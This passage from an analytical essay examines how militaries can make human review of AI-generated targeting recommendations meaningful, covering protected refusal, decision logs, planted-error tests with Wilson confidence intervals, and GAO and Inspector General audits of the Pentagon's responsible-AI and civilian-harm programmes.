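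An officer who recognises a mistake must also be free to act on it. This means that one reviewer's objection stops the strike until somebody resolves it, the reviewer need not prove the target is innocent, and commanders do not hold refusals against anyone. This arrangement delays a strike only when an officer objects, but the delay may be long, and a real launcher may get away.

No one seems to have tested protected refusal in a targeting cell. The nearest evidence is an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in which people relied less blindly on an automated aid if they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This gives some support to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, who want a named person to be accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets. But accountability could make things worse if officers must also answer for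 the number of targets struck, because they would then have a reason to approve more of them.

An officer's formal authority to refuse can also be worthless if refusing harms their career. A force could later review a sample of refusals and credit officers for those that proved right. It would also have to look at the ones that proved wrong, since an officer who refuses everything puts other soldiers at risk.

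### Logs

A useful log records what the reviewer saw, which version of the software and data produced it, how long the reviewer looked, what the reviewer decided and, if possible, what the target turned out to be. It has to include rejected targets, because nobody can work out how often reviewers refuse without them. Checking whether reviewers were right also requires knowing what the targets turned out to be.

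The best support for logging comes from accident inquiries such as the one into the Vincennes disaster, which relied on the ship's tapes. Recording clicks and screens takes up no one's time, but writing reasons does, and a reviewer who must give a reason for each of 40 targets will soon paste the same sentence for each one. The force must also keep the log out of enemy hands.

Logs do not stop a strike, and they fail if nobody reads them or if their funding is cut. The Army was building a shared database of civilian harm and planned to launch it in October 2025. According to the DoD Inspector General, user tests found the database still unusable, and the Army then stopped funding it. The Intercept (2026) reports that on the day the inspector general's findings came out, the commander of the war in Iran said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and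 schools. The database was meant to help with such checks.

### A test with planted errors

A force can measure how well all these safeguards work together by adding known mistakes to the recommendations that reviewers check. Suppose the organisers of an exercise mix 950 recommendations they know are right with 50 they know are wrong, such as one that gives a bakery's coordinates as a launcher's location. If the reviewers approve 10 of the 50, the wrong-advice acceptance rate is 20 per cent.

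With only 50 planted errors, luck could have moved the result a good deal. A standard way to allow for this is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate, 0.2, *n* is the number of planted errors, 50, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The result runs from about 11 to 33 per cent. Larger tests with the same observed rate would narrow it:

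| Planted errors | Approved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 11% to 33% |
| 200 | 40 | 15% to 26% |
| 500 | 100 | 17% to 24% |

Fifty errors are enough to rule out that these reviewers approved nearly everything in this exercise. But if the software makes a hundred similar mistakes a day, the commander can't tell from this result whether to expect about 11 wrong strikes or about 33. Fifty errors are also too few for ranking units. If a neighbouring unit approved 15 of its 50, the difference could easily be chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a true approval rate of 20 per cent from one of 30 per cent, the organisers would need roughly 290 planted errors in each unit.

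The interval also assumes that the planted errors are independent and equally likely to be approved. If five reviewers saw ten errors each, and one approved all ten while the others approved none, the unit's rate would still be 20 per cent, but only one reviewer would need help. The average can also hide differences between types of error. Suppose 40 of the planted errors were wrong coordinates and 10 were outdated database entries, and the reviewers caught all the wrong coordinates but none of the outdated entries. Their rate would again be 20 per cent, although they had shown no ability to catch the kind of mistake that apparently led to the strike in Minab.

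The organisers must also count how many of the 950 correct recommendations the reviewers reject, because reviewers who rejected four-fifths of all recommendations at random would get about the same score. To test for errors of omission, the organisers would have to remove correct marks, such as the software's warning about a clinic, and see who notices. They can also plant only the mistakes they have thought of.

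Reviewers who expect a test will probably look harder, though some may take less care because nobody can die in an exercise. Reviewers may also do better in an exercise because it contains more errors than real work. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, found that people missed 7 per cent of the objects they were looking for when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. A reviewer who catches four planted errors in five could therefore do much worse with software that is nearly always right.

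Airport security systems partly solve this problem by inserting images of fictional weapons into the X-rays of real bags during ordinary shifts and telling the screener afterwards. A targeting cell could insert fake targets in the same way, but it would need an extremely reliable way to prevent an attack on any fake that a reviewer approved. Reviewers might also approve a doubtful target because they believed it was a fake and somebody would catch it. It would be safer to replay old recommendations, now known to be right or wrong, in training shifts that look like any other. Repeated tests might also keep reviewers alert, but the measured rate of catching errors would then hold only as long as the tests continued.

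### What auditors found at the Pentagon

*Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined how the Pentagon applies its own principles for responsible AI. A 2021 memorandum set out six tenets on matters such as oversight and testing. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. The auditors surveyed ten Pentagon organisations about one selected use each, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. The selected uses included tools that identify targets automatically, process surveillance data or support tactical decisions.

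Most of the ten had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four officials said their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, as KJZZ reports. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. This is somewhat reassuring, since a team that has found no risks may not have looked for them.

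Officials answered about their own projects, and the auditors selected the ten projects, so the survey does not show that 40 percent of all Pentagon AI ignores the tenets. Some projects were also at an early stage. The answers about monitoring still matter for human approval. If nobody monitors a system in use, trainers will not learn about its new mistakes, and reviewers will keep trusting a confidence score that may no longer be accurate.

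The office that should help with this is small. Its Responsible AI Division had filled three of ten authorised posts in February 2026, and officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) also reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI remained incomplete in April, and that the working council on the subject did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon accepted the auditors' recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing, but had done neither by 22 October. The division's duties may also be unclear to the rest of the Pentagon, because the DoD Inspector General had previously found this problem with its parent office.

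Officials told GAO that the division's task was to speed up AI adoption by building trust through rigorous testing and monitoring. That makes sense if soldiers distrust a good system, but an office that has to speed up adoption may find it hard to tell officers to trust a system less.

The inspector general's report of May 2026 covered the 2022 plan on civilian harm and did not examine AI. The plan has 11 objectives and 133 actions, and the report found that the Pentagon had not fully met any of the objectives by its deadline at the end of September 2025. In February 2025 most of the work was going fairly well, and six or seven objectives were mostly complete (the report gives both figures). That month two senior officials proposed cutting or abolishing much of the programme. The defence secretary had announced no decision by April 2026, but commands had long since stopped work, reassigned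 staff and let funding lapse. One command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025.

People disagree about whether the report is too harsh or too mild. The Joint Staff disputed several findings, and the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, rejected the recommendation to draw up a plan for complying with the laws on civilian harm. A former head of harm assessments at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre told The Intercept that the report was a "whitewash" that played down how much the department had dismantled. Just Security notes doubts about the inspector general's political independence, but says that many findings match earlier research by CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in war. Policy officials also limited the inspectors' access, refusing to let them observe a steering committee meeting or use the committee's tool for tracking progress.

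The abandoned work included several of the safeguards that human approval of AI advice would need, such as red teams, training on bias and a database of past mistakes. Maven's role in targeting grew while the Pentagon was cutting these safeguards.

Neither audit measured how often reviewers approve wrong recommendations. In May, the DoD Inspector General (2026) announced another evaluation, this one of how US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, runs its targeting cycle. To measure this error rate, the inspectors could ask the command to show its reviewers a few hundred recommendations with planted errors.
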